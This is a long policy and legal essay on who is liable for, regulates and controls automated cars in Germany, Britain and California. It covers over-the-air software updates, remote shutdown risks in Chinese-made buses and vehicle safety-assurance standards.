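The victim of a road accident in Germany seldom needs to establish who was driving. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a motor vehicle is liable for the injuries and damage that its operation causes, even if nobody made a mistake. The main exception is force majeure, such as a sudden landslide. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's compulsory insurer. The keeper's liability for death and injury is normally limited to €5 million per event, or €10 million if the use of an automated driving function caused the damage.

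The driver is also liable unless he can show that he was not at fault, for instance because he used the function as intended and had no reason to take over. A technical supervisor is better protected, because the victim has to prove the supervisor's fault. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor, so she should not normally have to pay damages out of her own savings for wrongly approving a manoeuvre.

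British law has no general rule of this kind for cars, and someone injured by a human driver usually has to prove negligence. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* removes that burden if a car on the government's list was driving itself. The insurer must pay if the car at least partly caused the accident, but may pay less if the victim contributed to it. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer. This part of the 2018 Act has been in force since April 2021, so it does not depend on the unfinished parts of the 2024 Act.

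An insurer may refuse to compensate an insured person who failed to install a software update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer must still compensate a pedestrian hit by the car, but it may recover that money from the insured person to the extent that the policy allows.

Britain and Germany treat an injured driver very differently. A British insurer must compensate the driver as it would anyone else hurt in the accident, unless the accident was wholly due to the driver's negligence in letting the car drive itself at the wrong time. German keeper liability excludes people who were involved in operating the vehicle, which probably includes a Level 3 driver. A driver without separate insurance for their own injuries would then have to sue the manufacturer.

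### Suing the manufacturer

Claims against manufacturers have been difficult because injured people had to prove a defect in software they could not inspect. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes this easier for products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, so two identical cars sold a month apart could fall under different rules.

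The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, so a company that supplies driving software can be liable alongside the car maker. Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. But a car does not become defective merely because better software appears later.

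The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can help her in several ways:

- If she presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
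- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

The company may rebut each presumption. It can also argue that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may exclude this defence.

The hardest question will be what counts as a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed vehicle may not prove a defect, because no software detects everything. The result may depend on whether the court compares the software with a careful human, who would probably see a stationary car in daylight, or with a competitor's software, which might miss it too. Comparison with a careful human seems fairer to victims, because otherwise an entire industry could lower the standard by making the same mistake.

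In Germany, the keeper of a Level 4 vehicle must store data about accidents and near-accidents, including the vehicle's speed, its software version, commands sent from outside and any manoeuvres that the technical supervisor approved. A crash victim can also use this data as evidence, and has a right to the data she needs for her claim. She demands it from the keeper, so she does not first have to persuade a court that the manufacturer's software was probably at fault.

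California's Supreme Court made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), it shifted part of the burden of proof to them. Once a claimant shows that a product's design caused her injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A robotaxi company would then have to explain, for example, why its software waited for a second radar reading before braking.

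### Why make someone pay without fault?

The traditional justification for holding a car's keeper liable without fault is that he put a dangerous machine on the road for his own benefit, whereas a pedestrian it hits gained nothing from the trip. German law has accepted a version of this argument since 1909, though such liability can seem unfair to a keeper who maintained his car perfectly.

The difficulty of proving negligence is a better reason for strict liability when a company controls the software. Suppose a fleet causes €10 million of harm a year, and a safety check costing €3 million would reduce this to €5 million. If the company has to pay for all the harm, the check lowers its total costs from €10 million to €8 million, so the company has a reason to introduce it. Now suppose that victims have to prove negligence and can do so for only a fifth of the harm. Without the check, the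 company pays €2 million, which is less than the check would cost. It therefore saves money by leaving the check out, and victims bear the other €8 million of harm. Strict liability corrects this by making the company pay for all the harm, and a judge does not have to understand the software to apply it.

Insurance strengthens the case because an insurer can spread one loss over thousands of policies, which an injured cyclist cannot do. But it weakens the incentive to prevent crashes unless premiums rise for cars that crash more often.

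Strict liability can penalise safer technology if it applies only to software. Suppose human drivers cause ten serious crashes over some distance and software causes six over the same distance. If victims can prove negligence in only half of the crashes caused by human drivers, insurers pay for five of those but for all six caused by software, so the safer technology costs them more. Britain runs this risk because the 2018 Act covers only cars that drive themselves. Germany largely avoids it because a car's keeper is strictly liable whether a person or software is driving. Extending the British rule to human drivers would remove the penalty and leave fewer victims without compensation. It would also raise the cost of insuring ordinary cars, which may explain why governments are reluctant to do it.

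### Who can be punished?

Criminal liability depends more on who had control, because punishing someone for a crash he could not have prevented would be hard to justify. In Germany, a driver who ignores a takeover request, or a technical supervisor who approves a dangerous manoeuvre without looking at the images, may be guilty of negligently causing bodily harm if somebody is injured. Authorities can fine companies, but German law does not hold them criminally liable, so prosecutors who suspect the manufacturer have to find an individual whose negligence contributed to the crash. This is difficult when hundreds of engineers worked on the software.

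The 2024 British Act addresses this problem with a provision, not yet in force, that makes it an offence for a company to give the government false or misleading safety information about its vehicles, or to withhold information it must provide. The maximum sentence for an individual is five years in prison. This rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. For example, a company that hid tests in which its software missed stationary cars at night could face the more serious charge after a fatal crash of that kind.

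Regulations may require the company to name an individual responsible for this information. If the company commits the basic offence, that person does too, unless he proves he took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. Senior managers are liable if they consented to or connived in the offence. These rules would give prosecutors somebody inside the company to charge, which would have been useful in a case like Tempe. But the Act itself requires only that the named individual consent to the role, not that he have any power over the tests, so a company could nominate a junior compliance officer who would be blamed for tests he did not control.

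A Californian case shows why it is practical for the law to target what companies disclose. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 m while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and in November 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. The prosecution concerned the report rather than the driving, and proving that a company concealed a fact is much easier than proving that a particular engineer should have foreseen this sequence of events.

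### Who answers to the regulator?

To get type approval in Europe, a manufacturer applies to one country's authority, and other countries that apply the same rules accept the result. Until now, the UN rules on automation have covered driver assistance and automated lane keeping, but not the full range of driverless vehicles.

A new UN regulation on automated driving systems is meant to fill this gap. UNECE's vehicle forum voted for it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is not yet legally adopted, although the vote led many reports to describe it that way. In a notification of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) said that the draft, provisionally numbered 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement object within six months. It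 would then enter into force on the day of its adoption, at the end of January 2027.

The draft requires manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that they must manage safety throughout the system's life, use credible tests and monitor the vehicles after deployment. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It harmonises only approval, so each country will still decide who bears civil and criminal liability for a crash. The United States and China are not parties to the 1958 agreement, so the regulation will not bind them.

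Germany already approves Level 4 vehicles under its own law or EU rules, and a separate authority must approve the area where they operate. If the Federal Motor Transport Authority revokes a vehicle's operating permit, the manufacturer can challenge the decision, but the revocation stays in force in the meantime. Manufacturers can set many of the weights in their planning software, but the German parliament has set the rules for unavoidable harm. The system must give human life the highest priority, and if it must endanger one person or another, it may not choose between them by personal characteristics such as age.

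Under the 2024 British Act, each authorised vehicle will have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. This company will often be the manufacturer, but the Act does not require it to be. The government may suspend or withdraw an authorisation after a single traffic infraction. It may also order the company to change its practices, pay a penalty, or compensate road users for damage, inconvenience or annoyance. A company whose cars blocked junctions for hours, as Waymo's did in San Francisco, could face all three orders without proof of a crash.

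Until the Act is fully in force, British regulators are using a pilot scheme. Companies need vehicle approval (usually an exemption order) and a place on the list under the 2018 Act. They must report safety-related events within 24 hours and follow up within 30 days. A service that carries passengers like a taxi or bus also needs a permit, which Jones Day notes requires the consent of the local licensing authority or bus-franchising body. A British city can therefore refuse a robotaxi service before it starts, whereas San Francisco had to negotiate with a company the state had already approved.

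In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing and deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission issues permits for carrying passengers. Since 1 July 2026, the state law that requires an emergency phone line has also let police give the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a car breaks a traffic rule. The manufacturer must send the notice to the Department within 72 hours. The law sets no fine for the notice, so its effect depends on whether the Department acts on it, for example by restricting or suspending the permit.

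Federal law regulates the vehicle itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply, without type approval. NHTSA can demand crash reports and order recalls, including those that require only a software update. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in early 2026, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case and would limit the states' power to regulate how driving systems perform. If Congress passed it in that form, California might keep its traffic rules but lose some influence over the software that follows them.

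The EU's AI Act has little direct influence on cars. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, including by overriding and stopping them. But Article 2(2) exempts systems that are high-risk because they belong to products covered by certain older safety laws, including the EU's vehicle type-approval law. The European Commission must instead take the AI Act's requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes future vehicle rules. A manufacturer that sells a car its driver cannot override therefore does not currently breach Article 14, although it may well breach the vehicle regulations.

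The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not bring driving software under Article 14. They postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review. The AI Act could still apply to other software that a fleet operator uses, because one of its high-risk categories covers systems that allocate work based on individual behaviour or monitor employees' performance. An operator in the EU that used such a system to manage its remote assistants might have to ensure human oversight of their schedules, though the Act would not require it for the car they were assisting.

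### One crash under three laws

Suppose a man is reading a message while a Level 3 function drives his car at 90 km/h on a motorway. The software does not detect a broken-down car in his lane and issues no takeover request. His car hits the other car and injures the woman inside.

In Germany, the keeper's insurer pays her, but it may pay less if she contributed to the crash, for instance by leaving her lights off in the dark. The man is still the driver, so his liability depends on whether he should have noticed the problem. If her hazard lights were visible from 200 m, someone watching the road would have had eight seconds to react. But he was entitled to look away, so lights he could have seen only by watching the road probably do not count as obvious circumstances. A passenger shouting at him to brake probably would count as an obvious circumstance, and if he ignored the passenger, he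 would be liable and a court could convict him.

In Britain, as of October 2026, the outcome depends on whether the car is on the government's list of self-driving vehicles. If it is not, the law treats the man as an ordinary driver who was reading his phone, and he can expect to be prosecuted. If it is, the insurer must pay the woman without proof of negligence, but the man has no criminal immunity yet because the sections that grant it are not in force. Once they are, he will commit no offence through the way the car drove. The government will instead investigate the authorised self-driving entity, and prosecutors may become involved if it concealed earlier failures of the same kind.

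The British immunity could discourage a last-second rescue. A user-in-charge who looks up, sees a stopped car ahead and does nothing keeps his full protection. If he grabs the wheel and hits a motorcyclist in the next lane, he has taken control, and a court may ask whether a careful and competent driver would have done better. The Act refers to what such a driver would do "in the circumstances", so a sensible court would allow for the fact that he had half a second. Still, a lawyer's safest advice would be to leave the wheel alone, even though steering away might protect the people in the stopped car. German law handles this better because it obliges the driver to act when the danger is obvious.

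Now suppose a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat hits the woman's broken-down car in San Francisco. She can sue the company for negligence or for a defective product. If a remote assistant negligently told the car to continue, the company will normally be liable if the assistant is an employee, but the claim may be more complicated if the assistant is an outside contractor. California requires the manufacturer to have at least $5 million in insurance or other financial security, so there should be money to pay her. Police can send a notice of noncompliance, the Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict the permit, and NHTSA can seek a recall if the same fault affects the whole fleet.

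| Question | Level 3 car in Germany | Level 3 car in Britain, once the 2024 Act is in force | Robotaxi in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the driver? | the man in the seat | the man, as user-in-charge | legally, whoever engaged the system, presumably the company |
| Who pays the victim? | the keeper's insurer, without proof of fault | the car's insurer, without proof of fault | the company or its insurer, if she proves negligence or a defect |
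| Who can be punished? | the man, if he missed a request or an obvious sign | the company, if it hid safety information; the man only in exceptional cases | the company, most easily for misleading the authorities |
| Who answers to the regulator? | the manufacturer | the authorised self-driving entity | the companies that hold the permits |

Responsibility matches control most closely in the last row, because the companies there can revise the software or take the cars off the road. The match is fairly close in the third row too, although the man in Germany has to notice a problem while he is allowed to look elsewhere. The duty to pay does not follow control in the same way. The keeper of a private Level 3 car cannot change its software, but German law makes him liable because the victim can find him easily and he has to be insured.

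Recovering the cost from the manufacturer is supposed to return it to the party in control, but whether an insurer tries depends on how much money is at stake. If a software error damages a bumper and the repair costs €4,000, an insurer will not spend €20,000 on an expert report to prove the error. It will pay the claim and raise premiums, and the manufacturer will hardly be affected. An insurer that finds 500 such claims against the same model has €2 million at stake, which justifies paying for the report.

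## Who can change the software's rules after the car is sold?

After a car is sold, the manufacturer largely keeps the power to change its software. It can use that power to repair a dangerous fault in a million cars within days, or to make the same cars drive more aggressively. An insurer with 500 claims against one car model can make the manufacturer pay for a software error, but neither the insurer nor the cars' owners can correct it.

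### How an update reaches a car

Engineers at the manufacturer or a supplier prepare a new version of the software, test it and add a digital signature that shows the file is genuine. Each car downloads the file over a mobile network or the owner's Wi-Fi, checks the signature and usually installs the update while parked.

UN Regulation 156 governs this process, and the European Union has made it one of the requirements for type approval, according to EUR-Lex. Under the original English text, reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its update procedures, valid for at most three years. It then has to do the following for each update:

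1. Identify the target cars and confirm that the update suits their last known hardware and software.
2. Assess whether the update affects an approved system, or adds or alters functions.
3. Notify the approval authority if the change affects what it approved. The authority either accepts that the vehicle still complies or demands a new test report.
4. Ensure that each car has enough power to finish, and can return to the old version or a safe state if the installation fails.
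5. Record the update's purpose, the systems it affects and whether the manufacturer sought approval.

The manufacturer itself judges whether an update affects the car's approval, so an authority may never assess an update that changes how the car treats other people. Suppose an engineer halves the weight that the planning software gives to risk, and the car starts to overtake cyclists it used to follow. If no regulation limits that weight and no approval test covers that situation, the manufacturer could conclude that the approval is unaffected. The authority can inspect the records later, but it has to know what to look for. A newer version of the regulation makes this somewhat easier. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, it requires a software identification number for every approved system that the manufacturer plans to update.

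The owner has less say than the authority. The manufacturer must show that the "vehicle user" can learn what an update is for, what it changes and how long it takes, but the regulation does not require the user's consent. Its definition of a vehicle user even includes the manufacturer's employees. Not requiring consent makes sense for a robotaxi, whose passengers have no reason to approve software, but it lets the manufacturer of a private car decide whether the owner can refuse an update.

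The United States has no type approval, so nobody has to approve an update in advance. NHTSA intervenes if it suspects a defect.

### Tesla's rolling stops

In late 2020, Tesla gave selected drivers a version of its supervised driving software that could roll through junctions with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). It did this only where the speed limit was 30 mph or lower and it detected no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Rolling through a stop sign is illegal, though many American drivers do it. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to a recall and disabled the feature in 53,822 cars with another update. In its recall report, Tesla said it knew of no crashes caused by the feature.

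Tesla wrote and sent both updates, the second under pressure from the regulator. Drivers did not have to do anything to receive the correction. Tesla's cars normally wait for the owner to start or schedule an installation, so drivers could probably have postponed it, but they could not have kept the rolling stops and still received later versions. The pedestrians at those junctions had no say in either update.

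Giving owners more choice weakened a later recall. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy, noting that owners had to opt in to part of it and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

German authorities can be much stricter with owners. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the Federal Motor Transport Authority ordered a recall to change the engine software. Some owners refused the update, and local authorities banned their cars from the road. In 2018, a higher administrative court in North Rhine-Westphalia upheld such bans. The case for compelling owners to accept an update is at least as strong when the software controls the brakes as when it controls exhaust emissions.

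It is reasonable to give owners the right to refuse an update that changes comfort or adds a function they never wanted. Zastrow (2021), of the car maker Stellantis, expected manufacturers to add functions such as driver assistance to cars already on the road, so owners will face this choice more often. Refusal is hard to defend when an update protects people outside the car. Manufacturers should therefore release the two kinds of update separately, so that an owner can get safer braking without accepting a new style of overtaking.

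### What users may choose

Users can adjust some of the software's behaviour themselves, within limits that others set.

| Choice | What a user can usually decide | Who sets the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Route | the destination, and roads to avoid, such as motorways; in a robotaxi, often only the destination | the company that ranks the routes, and the fleet operator |
| Driving style | the gap to the car ahead, or a calmer or brisker profile | mostly the manufacturer |
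| Speed above the limit | under UN rules for driver assistance, only by pressing the accelerator; in some American cars, a lasting setting | regulators in Europe, mostly the manufacturer in the United States |
| Function on or off | driver assistance at any time; speed assistance only until the next start | regulators |

Route settings work well for preferences that people can state in advance. But a woman who normally avoids a certain neighbourhood may want the quickest route through it when she is going to hospital. The company that ranks the routes may also have its own interests, such as sending cars past shops that pay for advertising. A driver can ignore a navigation system's suggestion and take another road, but a robotaxi passenger is already on the route by the time she notices.

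Driving profiles give users less control than they appear to. In October 2025, Tesla added a profile called "Mad Max" to its supervised driving software in the United States. It drives faster and changes lanes more often than the other profiles. NHTSA asked Tesla for information and said that the person behind the wheel was responsible for obeying traffic law. But that person only selects the profile. Tesla's engineers set its speeds and gaps to other cars, and they can change them in the next update.

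### Does automation reduce a driver's autonomy?

In *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) argue that the answer depends on which kind of autonomy is at stake. They find three kinds in a 2020 report by experts the European Commission appointed.

One kind of autonomy is deciding how the car drives. When a driver slows down for a cyclist or waves a pedestrian across, she acts on her own values. Software that makes these decisions for her may restrict her autonomy, especially if she cannot override it in an emergency. Santoni de Sio and Fossa conclude that designs that leave the driver some control, such as conditional automation, better support this kind of autonomy.

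The second sense of autonomy is the freedom to live as one chooses, which often requires travel. Automation can support this freedom. A blind man could take a job on the other side of town without depending on a relative to drive him, and a commuter could read on the way to work or live further from it. These benefits require high or full automation, because someone who cannot drive usually cannot supervise the car either. So autonomy seems to be a reason for two incompatible designs.

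The third kind is people's ability to influence transport policy, including decisions about which of the other two should take priority.

The argument that more automation does not always mean less autonomy is convincing. But conditional automation (Level 3) is a poor example of shared control, because while it is active, the driver may be answering email and does not decide how the car responds to a cyclist ahead. Driver assistance is a better example, although it requires constant monitoring, which people do badly.

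The first two kinds also conflict less than they seem to, because they often concern different people. The blind man gives up no driving decisions when he takes a robotaxi, and his trip takes nothing away from a woman who enjoys driving. She would lose something only if cars that people can drive became very expensive or illegal. Someone who wants to read on the motorway and drive herself in the mountains needs a car that allows both, so a simple off switch may do more for her autonomy than a long menu of settings.

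In *Autonomy and Automation*, Fossa (2022) doubts whether preferences set in advance give users enough control over a fully automated car. They might if each setting keeps the same meaning. If "cautious" reliably adds half a metre when the car passes a cyclist, the user has made a choice about every cyclist she will meet, and the software will carry it out more consistently than she could. But she loses control of that choice if the manufacturer can reduce the extra distance in an update without telling her.

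### Settings that shift risk to other people

Some philosophers and lawyers would let users decide whom a driverless car protects when it cannot avoid a crash. In 2017, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" with settings from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. Supporters argue that this is a moral choice and that engineers have no special right or competence to make it for the people in the car. A user who chooses also takes on some responsibility for the result.

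Santoni de Sio and Fossa set out the case against leaving the setting to individual choice. The setting distributes danger in a public space, and it affects cyclists and pedestrians who cannot influence it. Many separate choices could also add up to a systematic disadvantage for one group, such as older people. For these reasons, they suggest that a parliament or government body should have the final authority.

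Even car users could end up worse off. Suppose that, per billion kilometres driven, the egoistic setting saves one of the car's own occupants but leads to three more deaths in other cars. Each buyer is safer with the egoistic setting, whatever other people choose. But if everyone chooses it, two more people die per billion kilometres than if nobody did. Gogoll and Müller made a similar argument in 2017 for one mandatory setting. Pedestrians would fare even worse, since they would bear some of the added risk and never benefit from the setting.

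The case against user choice seems stronger, but one part of the case for it still holds. A user could be free to accept more risk herself to protect others, as long as the law sets a minimum that she cannot lower. Even this freedom needs a limit, because children in the back seat have not agreed to the extra risk.

Crashes in which the software has to determine who gets hit are rare, so everyday driving settings probably matter more. A driving profile that lets the car pass cyclists more closely saves the passenger a few seconds on every trip, and the cyclist bears nearly all the added risk.

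### Suppliers, and a bus in a mine

A manufacturer that buys its driving software from a supplier may be able to install a new version but not write one, so it may depend on the supplier to change the software's rules. Owners depend on both the manufacturer and its suppliers. When the electric car maker Fisker went bankrupt in 2024, a leasing company agreed to buy about 3,000 of its unsold cars. The leasing company then learned that it might be impossible to move the cars' connected services to a server outside Fisker's control.

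Dependence becomes a security question when the supplier is in a rival state. In 2025, Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo area, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong in a disused mine, where the rock blocked outside signals. The bus could receive updates over the air, unlike a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL that Ruter also tested. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, a Romanian SIM card connected Yutong to the controls for its bus's battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

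Other findings were more reassuring. The cameras had no internet connection. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) reports that the bus had only one access point to critical functions, which makes the bus easy to isolate. It also reports that the systems were not as well concealed as one would expect of a secret shutdown device.

Yutong says that remote control is technically impossible. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says it sends updates only with the bus operator's explicit approval, and that these updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not vehicle control. This only partly addresses Ruter's concern, which was that someone could stop the bus, not steer it. Yutong's promise to ask for approval also does not show that it would be unable to connect without it.

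Ruter established that the connection exists and inferred that someone could use it to stop a bus. DonanımHaber's *İngiltere’de Çinli elektrikli otobüs krizi* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also considers a remote shutdown technically possible but found no concrete evidence that anyone had attempted one. Ruter reported no evidence of misuse either. These findings justify precautions but do not support an accusation of sabotage.

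General Motors, an American company, has openly used this kind of power. In October 2009, while police in Visalia, California, were chasing a stolen Chevrolet Tahoe, the company's OnStar service remotely reduced the car's engine power until it stopped. This was lawful and probably prevented a crash. It also proved that remote commands can stop an ordinary car, which the test in the mine was not meant to prove.

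The main worry with buses is how many of them a single supplier could affect. Roughly half of the Helsinki region's buses are electric and about half of those are Yutongs, according to MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"*. Yutong could therefore affect about a quarter of the fleet. Some Finnish bus companies have cut the remote connection, but they lose remote diagnostics and may have trouble with warranty repairs.

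Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) argue in *ITS Norway mener* that removing a SIM card does not solve the security problem. A technician can still load harmful software through a cable, and a disconnected bus gets security fixes later. The bus company would keep more of the benefits of connection by using a barrier it controls to hold each update until someone has inspected it. Ruter has said that it is developing firewalls and will set stricter requirements for new buses (Thubron, *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down*).

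The Danish transport company Movia told reporters in 2025 that the risk was not specific to Chinese buses. *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026) reports that Movia now plans to tighten its own security. Ruter would like to buy more European buses, but it has suggested that people who worry about naivety should look at private cars, according to *Ruter vil kjøpe flere busser fra Europa* (Viseth, 2026). That is a fair point, since many more people own connected cars than run bus fleets, and few car owners could install a firewall.

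### The American ban on Chinese and Russian software

A US Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 bars manufacturers from importing or selling passenger vehicles with certain software from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The rule covers automated driving systems and software that connects a car to outside networks. Under the rule's timetable, the software ban applies from model year 2027, which includes new cars now reaching dealers, and a similar ban on connectivity hardware follows with model year 2030. Also from model year 2027, manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell cars with the covered technology, even if they build them in the United States.

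One exception allows manufacturers to keep using software that existed before 17 March 2026, including some Chinese code, provided that no Chinese or Russian company maintains or alters it after that date.

The ban applies only to vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), so it does not cover a city bus like the one in the Norwegian mine. It also defines automated driving as Level 3 and above, which means it allows Chinese software that steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, unless that software also handles the car's communications.

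The government did not have to show that anyone had sabotaged a car to justify the ban. This is defensible because the first proof of sabotage might be thousands of cars stopping at once. But a ban based on nationality does not prevent mistakes by trusted companies. In November 2023, the American manufacturer Rivian sent out an update with the wrong security certificate, which disabled the central screens of some of its cars. A similar mistake in braking software would be dangerous.

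### What say does the public have?

People outside the car receive no update notices, and they can influence the software only through the rules it must follow.

At UNECE, governments vote on vehicle regulations, and industry bodies and other organisations can submit proposals. The documents on software updates listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* include papers from Japan, the associations of car makers and suppliers, and the FIA Foundation, a road safety charity. Anyone can read them, but a cyclist is unlikely to realise that a paper on "RxSWIN implementation" might concern her. Industry can also much more easily pay experts to attend every meeting.

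National procedures are more accessible. American agencies must normally publish proposed rules and consider public comments. Anyone may petition NHTSA to investigate a suspected defect, and the agency is supposed to decide within 120 days. Britain's 2024 Act requires the government to consult representatives of businesses, road users and road-safety groups before it sets the safety principles for self-driving vehicles. None of these procedures gives the public a say in a particular update before it reaches the cars.

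Santoni de Sio and Fossa give two reasons for involving the public more. People affected by a technology know things about their own lives that engineers and officials do not, and they need some real power to counter the companies that dominate its development. Santoni de Sio and Fossa also repeat a warning from the social scientist David Collingridge about road planners who asked citizens where a new road should go, but not whether they needed one. A city is in much the same position if it may comment on where robotaxis stop but cannot decide whether it wants them.

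The public could help set limits on how the software drives, such as the minimum distance to a cyclist or how far a car may exceed the speed limit. This would be more practical than holding public hearings on every update, which would delay urgent corrections. Manufacturers could update freely within the limits, but would have to publish any change in how their cars behave toward other road users. Tesla would then have had to announce its rolling stops before releasing them, and anyone who read the announcement could have pointed out that they were illegal.

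## What would assurance look like?

When a company says that it controls its cars, passengers and pedestrians need a way to check. Assurance means collecting evidence for such a claim and showing that the evidence supports it. In the car industry, nearly all of this work concerns safety. The industry considers evidence about who controls the software only where that control affects the risk of a crash.

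### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers usually use a safety case to set out their reasons for calling a vehicle safe. It starts with a claim, for example that a robotaxi is acceptably safe at junctions in one city where the traffic lights are out. It then gives an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The argument might be that a crossing can go wrong only if the car overlooks another vehicle, misjudges whose turn it is or stops in the middle, and that each of these is rare enough. The evidence is the tests and records that support each part of the argument. This layout helps critics, who can object that all the tests took place in summer, or that the argument leaves out what happens when a hundred cars stop at once.

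*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) traces the use of safety cases in Britain's offshore industry to the inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Many engineers now draw a safety case's argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and individual pieces of evidence at the bottom. New evidence can invalidate any branch. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), a report on a series of American workshops, adds that an argument is useful only in its intended context and should adapt when that context changes. For example, Waymo's confirmation checks at dark junctions needed another review as the fleet grew.

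### What the standards cover

Five standards deal with the safety of software that drives or helps to drive.

| Standard | What it covers | What it asks about people |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, second edition (2018) | faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems | how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | harm without a fault, such as a working camera whose software misreads the scene | foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching |
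| UL 4600, third edition (2023) | the safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision | how passengers, maintenance staff and other road users affect safety |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | errors in machine-learned parts, including errors that come from training data | mainly how engineers choose data and evaluate the result |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | design and testing of complete Level 3 and Level 4 systems | how user and system hand over the driving, and whether the user knows which of them is driving |

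The two most recent documents are specifications, which ISO publishes when a field is not yet settled enough for a full standard.

A radar with a broken wire falls under ISO 26262, while a radar that works as designed but mistakes a manhole cover for a van falls under ISO 21448. Under ISO 21448, engineers search for conditions that trigger such mistakes, redesign the function or restrict its use, and then argue that few unknown triggers remain. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, point out that the standard gives no guidance on how many are acceptable. UL 4600 sets no threshold for acceptance either. It lists the topics a safety case must address and leaves the developer to make the argument.

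In 2020, *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, found that most existing standards contained little or nothing about autonomy and uncertainty. The newer documents have improved on that, but all five treat people mainly as a source of risk or a means of reducing it, and none seems to make human control a goal in its own right.

### A safe car can be out of its driver's control

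Suppose a regulator accepts one serious crash per 10 million km, and the software in a supervised car would cause one per 20 million km if the driver never intervened. The driver is legally responsible for these crashes, but each develops in half a second, too fast for her to prevent it. The car meets the safety target, even though the driver has no control over the crashes she is responsible for.

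ISO 26262 treats controllability as just one way of lowering risk. If engineers add a second braking computer, the car becomes safer and the safety argument no longer relies on the driver. Nobody then has to check whether she can intervene, even though the law may still hold her responsible.

A driver can also have full control of a car and be very dangerous, as a drunk driver in an old car is. Control and safety therefore need separate evidence, and a crash rate is evidence only about safety.

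Fisher and colleagues also argue that certification sometimes has to look beyond outcomes and consider why a system acted. A car may break the speed limit because it has misread a sign, or because its software calculates that speeding briefly is the only way to avoid an accident. The speed is the same in both cases, but in the first the car has failed to apply a limit that people set for it, while in the second it may be following an exception that they wrote.

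### Three gaps

In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) combine engineering, philosophy and law to explain why assurance is so difficult for systems that make their own decisions. They describe three gaps:

- The semantic gap lies between what people want the system to do, much of which they never say, and the explicit specification from which engineers build it.
- The responsibility gap lies between contributing to an outcome and having enough control over it to deserve blame.
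- The liability gap is the risk that injured people bear their own losses because the usual conditions for compensation are not met.

All three have the same causes. Streets are too varied for anyone to describe completely, the software is too complex to predict, and it takes over decisions that used to depend on human judgment. Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning only moves the problem, because engineers no longer need to write a rule for every situation but now have to show that the learned behaviour matches intentions nobody wrote down. They give the example of software that puts the chance of a pedestrian in part of an image at 83%. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign.

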